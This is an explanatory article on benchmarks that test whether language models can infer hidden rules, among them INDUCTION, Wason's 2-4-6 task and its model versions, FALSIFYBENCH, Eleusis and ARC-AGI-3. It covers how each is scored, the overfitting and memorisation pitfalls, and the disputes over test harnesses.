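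The labels come from a planted formula, such as "every object that x has an S-arrow to has an S-arrow to some Q". To build a problem in the basic version, a program generates random worlds and keeps a world only if it rules out at least one rival formula that fitted all the earlier ones. The rivals come from a fixed pool of about 1,500, which includes simple shortcuts and slightly altered copies of planted formulas. Because the worlds are finite, software can check a submitted formula object by object, without anyone having to interpret it.

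### A formula and a list of cases

The worlds below are invented and smaller than the benchmark's. They have one property, P, and one kind of arrow, R. The planted rule is "x has an arrow to a P", or ∃y(R(x,y) ∧ P(y)) in symbols, where ∃ means "there is some". A solver might instead submit this list of cases:

- If no more than one object is P, pick the objects that are not P and have no arrow from a P.
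- If two or more objects are P, pick every object except a P that has an arrow from a P.

| World | Objects that are P | Arrows | Labelled | Compact formula picks | List of cases picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (given) | b | a→b, b→c, c→a | a | a | a |
| 2 (given) | a, b | a→b, b→c, c→a | a, c | a, c | a, c |
| 3 (new) | a | a→b, b→a, c→a | b, c | b, c | **c** |

Both rules fit the given worlds, but the list fails on the new one. It leaves out b because b has an arrow from a P, which is irrelevant to the planted rule.

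Batzoglou measures a formula's length as roughly the number of symbols, excluding brackets. The compact formula has 8 symbols, and the list has 57 when written out directly. For a stricter score, a formula must also be at most 25 symbols longer than the planted one, so the limit here would be 33 symbols. The 25-symbol allowance is generous, since many planted formulas have only about 15 symbols.

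Models submit lists of this kind. On one problem, the planted formula had 15 symbols. GPT-5.4 returned exactly that formula, while GPT-5.2 returned one with 70 symbols that also fitted every given world. On another problem, GPT-5.2 returned a 370-symbol formula that, like the list above, made the answer depend on facts about the world as a whole.

### Length and success on new worlds

Batzoglou then generated five new worlds for each of the 375 problems in the basic version and used them to test the formulas that had fitted the given worlds. In the table, a short formula is at most one symbol longer than the planted one.

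| Model | Fits all given worlds | Also within the length limit | Short formulas: new worlds matched | Longer formulas: new worlds matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 32.0% | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 33.9% | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.0% | 25.3% | 96.6% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.9% | 86.8% | 20.6% |

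GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would look equally good if the software checked only the given worlds. But about 58% of GPT-5.4's successful formulas were short, compared with 27% of GPT-5.2's. Combining those shares with the last two columns implies that GPT-5.4's formulas matched about 64% of the new worlds and GPT-5.2's about 36%.

Long formulas might do worse only because models write them for harder problems, so Batzoglou compared compact and bloated formulas that different models had submitted for the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the planted formula. The compact ones matched 86.9% of the new worlds, compared with 12.5% for the bloated ones, and did better on 92% of the problems. This is good evidence that long formulas are a sign of overfitting in this benchmark. The result may not hold elsewhere, because Batzoglou built the planted formulas from a library of fairly short templates.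 If some of the true rules had been long lists of exceptions, a length penalty would have penalised solvers for finding them.

The problems get much harder when the planted formula puts one "some" or "every" inside another. Grok 4 solved all the problems with a single "some" or "every", but only 16% of the hardest ones, and no other model did better on those. A common mistake was to replace "every" with "some", for instance by requiring at least one arrow from x to lead to a suitable object when every arrow from x must do so.

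Batzoglou also ran programs that search systematically for a formula, with up to 30 minutes per problem. A general search solved 48.8% of the basic problems. A search designed around the most common kinds of planted formula solved 65.9%, more than any of the language models tested, though stronger models have come out since.

### Contrasting worlds and hidden facts

INDUCTION has two other versions, with 200 problems each. In the contrastive version, the formula must match the labels in every "yes" world and must not exactly match those in any "no" world. The labels in a "no" world come from a shortcut that fits all the "yes" worlds. If world 3 above were a "no" world with only c labelled, the list of cases would fail because it reproduces that labelling exactly, while the compact formula would pass because it picks both b and c.

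The other version, existential completion, hides some facts about which objects have arrows between them. A formula passes if, for each world, at least one way of filling in the missing facts makes the formula fit the labels.

| Solver | All facts shown | Contrastive | Some facts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 79.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
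| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 79.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| General search program | 48.8% | 82.0% | 100.0% |

The higher scores in the last two columns are weaker evidence that a solver found the planted rule. In the contrastive version, even the short formulas that passed matched at most 17% of new "yes" worlds, whichever model wrote them. This is partly because the program needs "yes" worlds in which a shortcut works before it can build a "no" world that rules the shortcut out, and other simple formulas also work in those "yes" worlds. In one problem, the planted formula required an object to be both P and Q, and Gemini 3.5 Flash passed with a formula that left out Q.

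When facts are hidden, a long formula can benefit from the freedom to fill them in. GPT-5.4's score falls from 93.5% to 64.0% under the length limit.

### Samples that leave one answer

A formula that fails on INDUCTION's new worlds may still have been a reasonable reading of the given worlds, which do not rule out every rival formula. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that, in theory, can be identified from a known set of examples. Each rule changes or deletes letters in a string depending on a few neighbouring letters. For example, in strings of a's and b's, an a might become b whenever the letter before it is b. The solver writes this as "b ∘ a → b".

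The rules fall into three classes. What a letter becomes depends on the letters before it in the input in the first class, the letters before it in the output in the second, and the letters after it in the output in the third. A number k limits each rule to using the letter itself and k − 1 neighbours. For the input-based class, mathematicians have proved that all the strings of up to k letters, with their outputs, are enough to identify the function, and that an algorithm can find it efficiently. With two letters and k = 2, the non-empty strings are a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. In the example, ba becomes bb and the others stay the same.

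A solver that continues 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 31 has not made a mistake, because the circle formula fits all five terms. With a sufficient sample, every function in the class except the correct one contradicts at least one example, so a solver that submits a wrong function could have caught the error by checking it against the examples.

But the guarantee applies only within a class of rules. The same six examples also fit an output-based rule, which changes an a to b if the previous output letter is b.

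| Input | Rule that looks at the input | Rule that looks at the output |
|---|---|---|
| ba | bb | bb |
| baa | bba | bbb |

A solver therefore needs to know the class and the value of k as well, or the examples must include strings such as baa.

Each function also has a unique smallest set of rules, so Hua and colleagues can check separately whether a model found the function and whether its rules include any redundant ones. For instance, adding "an a after ab becomes b" to the rule above would be redundant because it would change no outputs.

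They control difficulty through the size of the alphabet, the number of rules and k. With four letters and k = 3, there are 4³ = 64 places where a rule could apply and, by their count, 41,664 ways to choose three of them. They list the length of the smallest rule set as one factor that made tasks harder. The number of examples also strongly affected performance, even when the prompt already included a sufficient sample. In theory the extra examples are unnecessary, but they give the model a longer prompt to process.

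Even o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, struggled with these classes, which are among the simplest in the theory. InductionBench scores for newer models are hard to find, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

### Rules applied in order

In *PBEBench*, Naik, Prakam and colleagues (2025) tested some later models, including GPT-5, on a related task based on historical linguistics, where researchers explain modern words by a sequence of sound changes. The Tusom word for "snail", for example, comes from an older form, *lin*. The final n disappeared, and another change then altered the i that was left at the end. If the changes had happened in the opposite order, the i would have survived.

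PBEBench replaces sound changes with random find-and-replace steps. Suppose one step turns b into a and another turns aa into c. In that order, ab becomes aa and then c. In the opposite order, there is no aa to replace when the aa step runs, so ab ends up as aa. The solver is given only the original and final strings, so it has to infer the intermediate ones as well as the steps.

Software runs the submitted steps and accepts any sequence that produces all the right outputs, even if it differs from the original. This is fair to a solver that finds a different solution, but no new strings test whether that solution is general. In the easier set, each problem has five pairs of strings and allows five steps, so one step per pair may sometimes be enough. Each problem in the main set has 50 pairs and allows only 20 steps, which leaves much less room to handle pairs individually.

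Models that reasoned at length did much better than those that did not, but even GPT-5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved fewer than 5% of the hard problems with long sequences. The number of steps predicted difficulty better than how the steps affected one another. PBEBench scores were also better than scores on other induction benchmarks at predicting how well models inferred real sound changes, so the difficulty is probably not just a product of the artificial format.

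### Rules in words, graded by a model

A rule can be stated in ordinary language, but then a person or a model has to grade it. For *A2RBench*, Ma and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort right answers into three groups by the quality of the reasoning. A computer science student independently sorted 90 of these answers and agreed with the model on 76. Random sorting would have agreed on about 30. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.77. Agreement on the causes of 90 wrong answers was 0.75 on the same scale.

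These figures are good enough for comparing large groups of answers, but the model and the student disagreed on about one answer in six. There was only one human grader, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed. GPT-5-mini was also one of the 14 models tested, so it graded some of its own reasoning.

The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 40.9% of the A2RBench tasks. On a subset of 108 tasks, it solved 39.8%, while people solved 68.5%. Some models depended on familiar symbols. When Ma and colleagues replaced the symbols but kept the rules, GPT-5 fell from 41.3% to 23.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 34.2% to 32.5%.

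*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) has a better check on its grader, Qwen3.5-27B, because it used two human raters. On a similar scale, the raters agreed with each other at 0.795, and the model agreed with them at 0.84 and 0.79.

In one of the games, a hero must choose a weapon to defeat a guardian. The guardian's class determines the weapon's size, and the guardian's role determines its colour. If every ranger in the examples were also a prophet, a solver could not tell whether class or role determined the size. Zheng and colleagues therefore choose examples that mix classes and roles enough to identify the rule. In a harder game, the class determines whether the role controls size or colour.

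People beat the best model by 13 points on a score that rewards winning in few attempts and by 30 points on stating the rule, although only seven people took part. Models that stated rules better generally played better too, but some played fairly well with a rule score near zero. In the harder weapon game, the two models that Zheng and colleagues examined did best when they had too few examples to identify the rule, and got worse with more. Their success tracked the chance of winning by picking a random weapon from the examples, so they were probably copying weapons they had seen. Stated rules help to expose wins achieved this way.

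### Knowing, writing and using a rule

A solver may know a rule that it cannot write down, like the people who could sort Reber's strings but could not explain how. Notation was rarely the obstacle in INDUCTION, where most models returned a readable formula for nearly every problem. Grok 4 did so for only 89.3% of the basic problems. It solved about 57% of the basic problems for which it gave a readable formula, and 50.7% of all the basic problems.

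A solver may also write a rule that it did not use. This can happen in HERO'S JOURNEY because the explanation and the play are separate. It cannot affect the score in INDUCTION, because the software applies the submitted formula regardless of how the solver arrived at it. The solver also cannot fail by misapplying a correct formula to a new world. But unless it can run the checking software, it still has to test candidate formulas itself on as many as ten worlds, and it may reject the right one by mistake.

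The formal language also determines which rules count as simple. The condition "two or more objects are P" takes 14 symbols in INDUCTION's language, because the language has no numbers. With a symbol for "at least two", the list of cases above would be much shorter. Some simple ideas, such as "x can reach a P by following arrows", have no first-order formula that works for worlds of every size. For worlds of up to 12 objects, spelling out the possible paths one step at a time takes about a hundred symbols. A solver that had found this rule could submit only a long formula, which a fixed length limit might reject. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), another benchmark that uses first-order logic, acknowledges the limits of that logic.

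## The 2-4-6 task and Eleusis: letting the solver choose its own tests

In most of the tests described so far, the designer chose the examples. A scientist has to decide what to observe, and a poor choice can leave a wrong idea unchallenged. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore built tests in which the solver proposes examples, learns whether each one fits a hidden rule, and decides when to announce an answer.

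### Wason's three numbers

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. Students who announced a wrong rule could carry on until the session ended after about 45 minutes.

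The true rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most people first guess a narrower rule. One student wrote down the first four triples in the table and announced that each number was two more than the last.

| Triple | Fits "add two each time"? | Wason's answer | The guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12 | Yes | Conforms | Survives |
| 14 16 18 | Yes | Conforms | Survives |
| 20 22 24 | Yes | Conforms | Survives |
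| 1 3 5 | Yes | Conforms | Survives |
| 6 4 2 | No | Does not conform | Survives |
| 1 4 9 | No | Conforms | Fails |

Any triple that goes up in twos also increases, so Wason answers "conforms" whichever of the two rules is true. These answers leave the odds between the rules unchanged, however many such triples the student writes. The triple 6 4 2 doesn't help either, because both rules exclude it. Only a triple that increases in some other way is diagnostic, and the solver has to think of one while believing the guess. This student announced three more wrong rules, all variations on equal steps, before trying 1 4 9 and finding the rule after 17 minutes.

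Of the 29 students, six got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Ten of the 22 were right at their second attempt. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. The students who were right first time had written an average of 8 triples before announcing, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong.

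Wason also compared each triple with the reasons the student had given up to that point. For every triple that fitted a reason, the successful students had 1.79 that did not, and the others had 0.24. The higher ratio could reflect attempts to refute guesses, but a student could also raise it by changing guesses. One successful student wrote nine triples, and every one fitted the reason beside it. Her reasons changed from even numbers rising in twos to even numbers rising in fours, then to ascending even numbers and finally to ascending numbers.

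### When a confirming test is the right one

Psychologists came to describe this behaviour as confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead described it as a positive test strategy, in which people try cases they expect to fit the rule. They argued that whether this is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows the possible relations when the guess is "add two each time".

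| The guess is | Example of a true rule | Can a triple that fits the guess refute it? | Can a triple that breaks the guess refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than the rule | Increasing numbers | No | Yes, 2 4 7 conforms |
| Broader than the rule | Consecutive even numbers | Yes, 1 3 5 does not conform | No |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes, 1 3 5 does not conform | Yes, 4 6 2 conforms |
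| Entirely separate | Decreasing numbers | Yes, every such triple fails | Yes, 6 4 2 conforms |
| Correct | Add two each time | No | No |

The fourth case can't arise in Wason's task, because 2, 4, 6 has to fit both the guess and the rule. Wason's choice of rule put most students in the first case, where confirming tests are useless. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the same students would have found their mistake as soon as they tried 1, 3, 5. A student who tested only triples that didn't fit the guess would never have found it.

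A solver doesn't know which case applies, but Klayman and Ha show that confirming tests are often more likely to refute a wrong rule. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stars have planets, and that an astronomer's rule picks out 100 stars, 60 of them correctly. Testing a random star that the rule picks out has a 40% chance of refuting it, because 40 of those 100 stars have no planets. Testing a random star from the other 900 has a 4.4% chance, because 40 of them do have planets. Confirming tests have the advantage here because planets are rare and the rule picks out about the right number of stars.

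Wason's task meets the first condition but not the second. Of the million ordered triples of numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 increase, but only 96 of those go up in twos. A student who picked triples at random would have refuted "add two each time" with about one triple in six.

Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task by Tweney and others, in which the experimenter calls increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED". People made even fewer tests they expected to fail, yet they found the rule more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for confirming examples of both. If a triple they expected to be MED turned out to be DAX, their guess about DAX was too narrow.

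### Number rules for language models

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turned Wason's task into a benchmark with 50 hidden rules about three numbers. A model could test up to 30 triples but submit only one answer, written as a line of Python code. Software then compared the answer with the true rule on more than 74,000 triples. The best of 20 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of the 50 rules.

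WILT also separates choosing tests from drawing conclusions. Banatt and colleagues gave each model the triples and answers that another model had collected, without that model's reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini found 13 of the 50 rules when it chose its own tests and 19 when it used those chosen by a version of GPT-4o. This suggests some of its failures came from its choice of tests, although a difference of six rules is small.

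Jhaveri and colleagues used a similar game to measure confirmation bias. On each of 45 turns, a model stated its current guess and tested a triple. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 73% of games, and Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning found it in 6%. Models that tested more triples that did not fit their guess tended to succeed more often. But when Qwen3-32B could reason first, its success rose from 33% to 41%, even though it made only 14 such tests for every 100 that fitted its guess, compared with 50 without reasoning. Reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses.

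They also tried two prompts that had helped people. One asked for a triple opposite to the last one in some respect, and the other used the DAX and MED labels. Averaged over both prompts, the six models that reasoned first improved from 42% to 56%. The five that did not reason first averaged 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% when asked for opposites and 13% with the two labels, which required them to keep track of two rules.

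### FALSIFYBENCH: starting from a guess that is too narrow

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) is a benchmark based on Klayman and Ha's analysis. It replaces numbers with categories of things, partly because language models have very likely read about the 2-4-6 task. A model sees three items, such as "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and has to find the intended category, here "animal". All three items come from a narrower category, "vertebrate", so early guesses tend to be too narrow, as in Wason's task. Each of the 100 games lasts up to 20 turns. On each turn, the model either tests three new items and states its current guess, or announces an answer.

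Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games. GPT-OSS-120B won 68%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, won 41%. Reasoning did not help every small model, since GPT-5-Nano won only 12%.

The models that made more confirming tests generally won fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Confirming tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's total and 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning.

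To find out which tests could have exposed a mistake, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini label how each guess related to the true category. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. Tests refuted the current guess 59% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B, 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. This rate fell as the share of confirming tests rose (correlation −0.94), but the design makes that nearly inevitable, because only a test outside a narrow guess can refute it. A model that always tested outside its guess would do well here without judging which kind of test it needed. Games in which the first guess is likely to be too broad would show whether a model can switch to testing inside its guess.

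Some failures had little to do with the choice of tests. In one game, GPT-5.2-Chat had to find the rule "artifact" from the examples "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid". On turn 11 it guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was too narrow. Later answers showed that chair, car and computer also fit the rule. "Man-made objects" would have matched every answer in the game, but the model never proposed it. Instead it guessed "contains the letter 'o'", although "relay" and "chair" have no "o". It later guessed "countable nouns", although earlier answers had shown that cat, dog and bird did not fit. GPT-5.2-Chat made guesses about spelling or sound in 92% of the games it lost.

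Each model also judged its own games, so some of the answers to its tests were wrong. A human checked one test and one announcement per game, and most models' judgements were 85% to 95% accurate. Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of these errors on winning. But if a judge is right 90% of the time, about 65% of games with ten tests would include at least one wrong answer, and checking one test per game would miss most of those games. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that wrong answers did no harm.

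Some of the stronger models also reached the right category but never announced it. They either abandoned it or ran out of turns.

### Eleusis and the decision to announce

In Eleusis, a card game Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s, players try to work out a secret rule about which cards they may play. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) adapts the game for a single player and bases part of the score on when the player announces the rule.

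The model holds 12 cards and plays one each turn. A card that obeys the rule joins a line of accepted cards, and any other card is set aside. For example, if colours must alternate and the line is 5♠, J♥, J♠, then 10♣ is rejected and A♦ is accepted. Other rules include "only aces" and "hearts, spades, clubs, diamonds, in that order". Each turn, the model also states its best guess at the rule and its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to announce the guess.

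A second language model translates each guess into code, and software compares it with the true rule on 100 random continuations of the game. A guess counts as correct if it agrees with the true rule on every card from then on. For example, if the true rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, "only red cards" is also correct.

A round lasts up to 30 turns, and the score is 31 minus the number of turns taken, minus 2 for each wrong announcement. Louapre summarises a model's timing with a boldness index, which is twice its average number of wrong announcements minus the average number of turns it waits when it already has the right rule. The table shows four invented solvers that all find the rule on turn 10.

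| Solver | Wrong announcements | Announces the right rule | Score | Boldness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well timed | 0 | Turn 10 | 21 | 0 |
| Overcautious | 0 | Turn 14 | 17 | −4 |
| Reckless | 3 | Turn 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Reckless, then overcautious | 2 | Turn 14 | 13 | 0 |

The index shows which kind of mistake lowers a model's score more, but not the total loss. The best and worst solvers in the table both have an index of 0.

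Louapre tested 12 entries, including one model at two levels of reasoning, on 26 rules with three rounds each. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0, followed by the open model Kimi K2 with 16.2. GPT-5.2 scored about 15, although it eventually solved 95% of its rounds, more than any other model. It made only 0.28 wrong announcements per round but, after finding the rule, waited 3.5 turns on average before announcing it, which gives it a boldness index of about −2.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed recklessly and lost most of their points to wrong announcements.

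On the hardest quarter of the rules, GPT-5.2 solved 81% of rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 52%. So GPT-5.2 was better at finding rules, despite its lower score. A later table from Hugging Face, where Louapre works, adds three models. In that table, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 97% of its rounds but came only fifth, because it waited 4.6 turns on average. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

To separate the two abilities, Louapre rescored the same games as if the models had announced every guess they stated, with no penalty for wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 17.0 to 20.5, and GPT-5.2 gained more than 4 points. The models' ranking changed little, so timing explains only part of the differences in their scores.

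### How sure is sure enough?

If a model would otherwise wait one more turn, announcing now gains 1 point if the guess is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. If the guess has probability p of being right, announcing now raises the expected score when p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p above 2/3, Louapre's threshold. But a model that would otherwise wait four turns gains 4 points if the guess is right, so it should announce whenever p is above 1/3.

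Most models were so overconfident that their stated probabilities were not useful here. When they stated 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. This figure counts turns, so a model that kept one wrong rule for ten turns added ten errors. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated of the original entries, with its stated confidence closest to its actual accuracy. Most of the others partly made up for their overconfidence by announcing a rule only when their stated confidence was at least 80%.

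Delaying the announcement of a correct rule is not always a mistake, because the solver may not yet have good evidence for it. Someone who thinks of "increasing numbers" on first seeing 2, 4, 6 has no reason yet to prefer it to "even numbers". The boldness index counts the tests that would distinguish the two rules as overcaution. No number of tests can remove all doubt, because more than one rule will always fit the results.

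### Why a solver fails

A solver in the 2-4-6 task can test more triples, unlike a solver given fixed examples, so stopping at "add two each time" is a mistake even though the guess fits all the evidence so far. Fixed examples can hide a solver's habit of looking for confirmation. If Wason had given the students 1 4 9 along with 2 4 6, the second example would have ruled out "add two each time", and their habit would not have mattered.

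But a failure is harder to interpret when the solver also chooses the evidence. It may have chosen poor tests, drawn the wrong conclusion from good ones, or waited too long with the right answer. WILT's exchange of tests helps detect the first two problems, and scoring guesses before the model announces them helps detect the third. No benchmark here combines the two methods. Free guesses also give a model more chances to hit on the rule by luck, and in Jhaveri and colleagues' game it gets 45 of them.

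Eleusis requires planning as well, because a player can test only the cards in its hand and each accepted card can change what may follow. One of the rules is that no card may be lower than the one before. A player who puts down a king early can then add only kings, and the game will reject every other card for the rest of the round. Those rejections would fit "only kings from now on" just as well, and Louapre's software would accept that answer. The player would get credit for describing the position it had created, without having found the rule that produced it. (The games of ARC-AGI-3 also make exploration part of the test.)

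## ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Players of Eleusis know that they are looking for a rule about which cards they may play. In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, players get unfamiliar video games and have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The best language models scored about 0.5% at first. By December one had scored 100%, although the same model scored 70.3% when different software ran the test.

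### What the player sees

The benchmark consists of 135 turn-based games. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for the yearly competition. Each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Language models get the grid as text. They learn from the prompt only that this is a game and that the goal is to win.

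The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82, in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to notice that a picture in the top left corner is the target, then line up the container and pour the paint to copy it.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Random moves get through the first level of the game ls20 about one time in 355. A player with a mistaken rule can also get through a first level, but will probably fail once later levels add to the game, so the later levels act as diagnostic items.

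Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions. The designers kept a game only if at least two people finished every level, the same minimum as for ARC-AGI-2.

### Counting actions

A completed level earns (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 100 earns (10/100)², or 1%, and one that takes 20 earns 25%. An unfinished level earns nothing. The baseline is the median action count among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. Official runs of commercial models stop at five times the baseline, so a level they complete earns at least 4%, and the 1% case can't occur.

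The Decoder reported that at launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and the maximum score per level was 100%. By April, ARC Prize had changed the baseline to the median and raised the maximum to 115%. *VISTA* (2026) gives the current formula as min(1.15, (h/a)²).

Later levels count for more. In a game with seven levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 7, out of 28, so a player who completes only the first level gets at most 3.6% for the game. The total for a game cannot exceed 100%, but a level above 100% can make up for weaker ones, so a player can get a perfect total without matching people on every level. For example, 115% on the last of seven levels offsets an average of 95% on the other six.

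The table shows invented solvers on a level with a baseline of 20 actions.

| Solver | Actions to find the rule | Actions to carry out the plan | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical successful person | 12 | 8 | 100% |
| Slow to find the rule, then plays well | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Finds the rule quickly, then plays badly | 12 | 28 | 25% |
| Finds the rule but runs out of actions | 12 | 88 | 0% |
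| Remembers the solution | 0 | 8 | 115% |

The score penalises trial and error, as its designers intended, but it can't distinguish slow induction from poor planning. The fourth solver is a false fail, and the last is a false pass. ARC Prize demonstrated the danger of memorised solutions by releasing a program that replays human games and scores 100% on the public set. ARC Prize does not use the public games for official scores.

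*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, however long a model reasons between them. This is reasonable for a test of induction, since the score then reflects how much evidence a solver needs and not how much computing it uses. But a model that considers thousands of possible rules before each move can get the same score as a person who considers two.

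### From 0.5% to 81.2%

The table gives the official scores of the leading models, leaving out results that used a special adapter (discussed below).

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

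The score for Opus 4.8 comes from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto. Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. This brought the total solved to six of the 25, according to The Decoder. Faisal reports that in the 4 December results, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, behind Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%.

Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Fields Model, which won on ARC-AGI-2, came second with 71.16%, and the third-place team scored 59.30%, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

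Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in 2025, with a score of 12.58%. Its entry was an image network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and used those predictions to search for a winning combination. The network completed 18 levels without needing to work out the goal. Counting only completed levels would have overstated its understanding, which is a good argument for a score that also depends on the number of actions.

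A score of 100% is also a higher standard than it seems. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline excludes people who failed to complete a level, whereas an average over all testers counts them as zeros. Squaring also penalises slow players heavily. If OpenAI's estimate is right, GPT-6 Astra had already beaten the average person by scoring 62.7% on the semi-private games, which are harder.

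### What a model can remember between moves

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% score on the harness, the software around a model during a test. A reasoning model writes private working before it replies, and the official harness deleted that working after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

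The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 grids. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of that level before a model finished it.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores are not directly comparable because OpenAI used the easier public games.

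ARC Prize replied that it gives every company's models the same set-up so that their scores are comparable. Chollet, its co-founder, then ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost.

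ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. The next table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
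|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each column. When the effort setting is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 points at medium effort.

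More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made no consistent difference with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work the game out again, and more effort per move would help it do so. But the evidence is limited, because the adapter scores were too close to 100% for extra reasoning to raise them much. More effort also lowered the total cost, since the model finished the games in fewer actions.

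### Which score is the better test of induction?

The adapter score is the better measure of whether a model can find a game's rules. Keeping a model's reasoning from earlier turns gives it no information about the game beyond what it got by playing, and the human players who set the baseline also remembered their earlier thinking. A model that works out the rule on move 10 but has lost it by move 11 is a false fail, and the Standard harness makes such failures more likely.

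The Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes for its own later use. Writing such notes resembles stating a rule, but a model can find a rule without recording it well. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the Standard harness but by only 2.5 points with the adapters (100% against 97.5%). The smaller gap suggests that Argon was mostly worse at working from notes, though the Standard scores alone might make it look much worse at finding rules.

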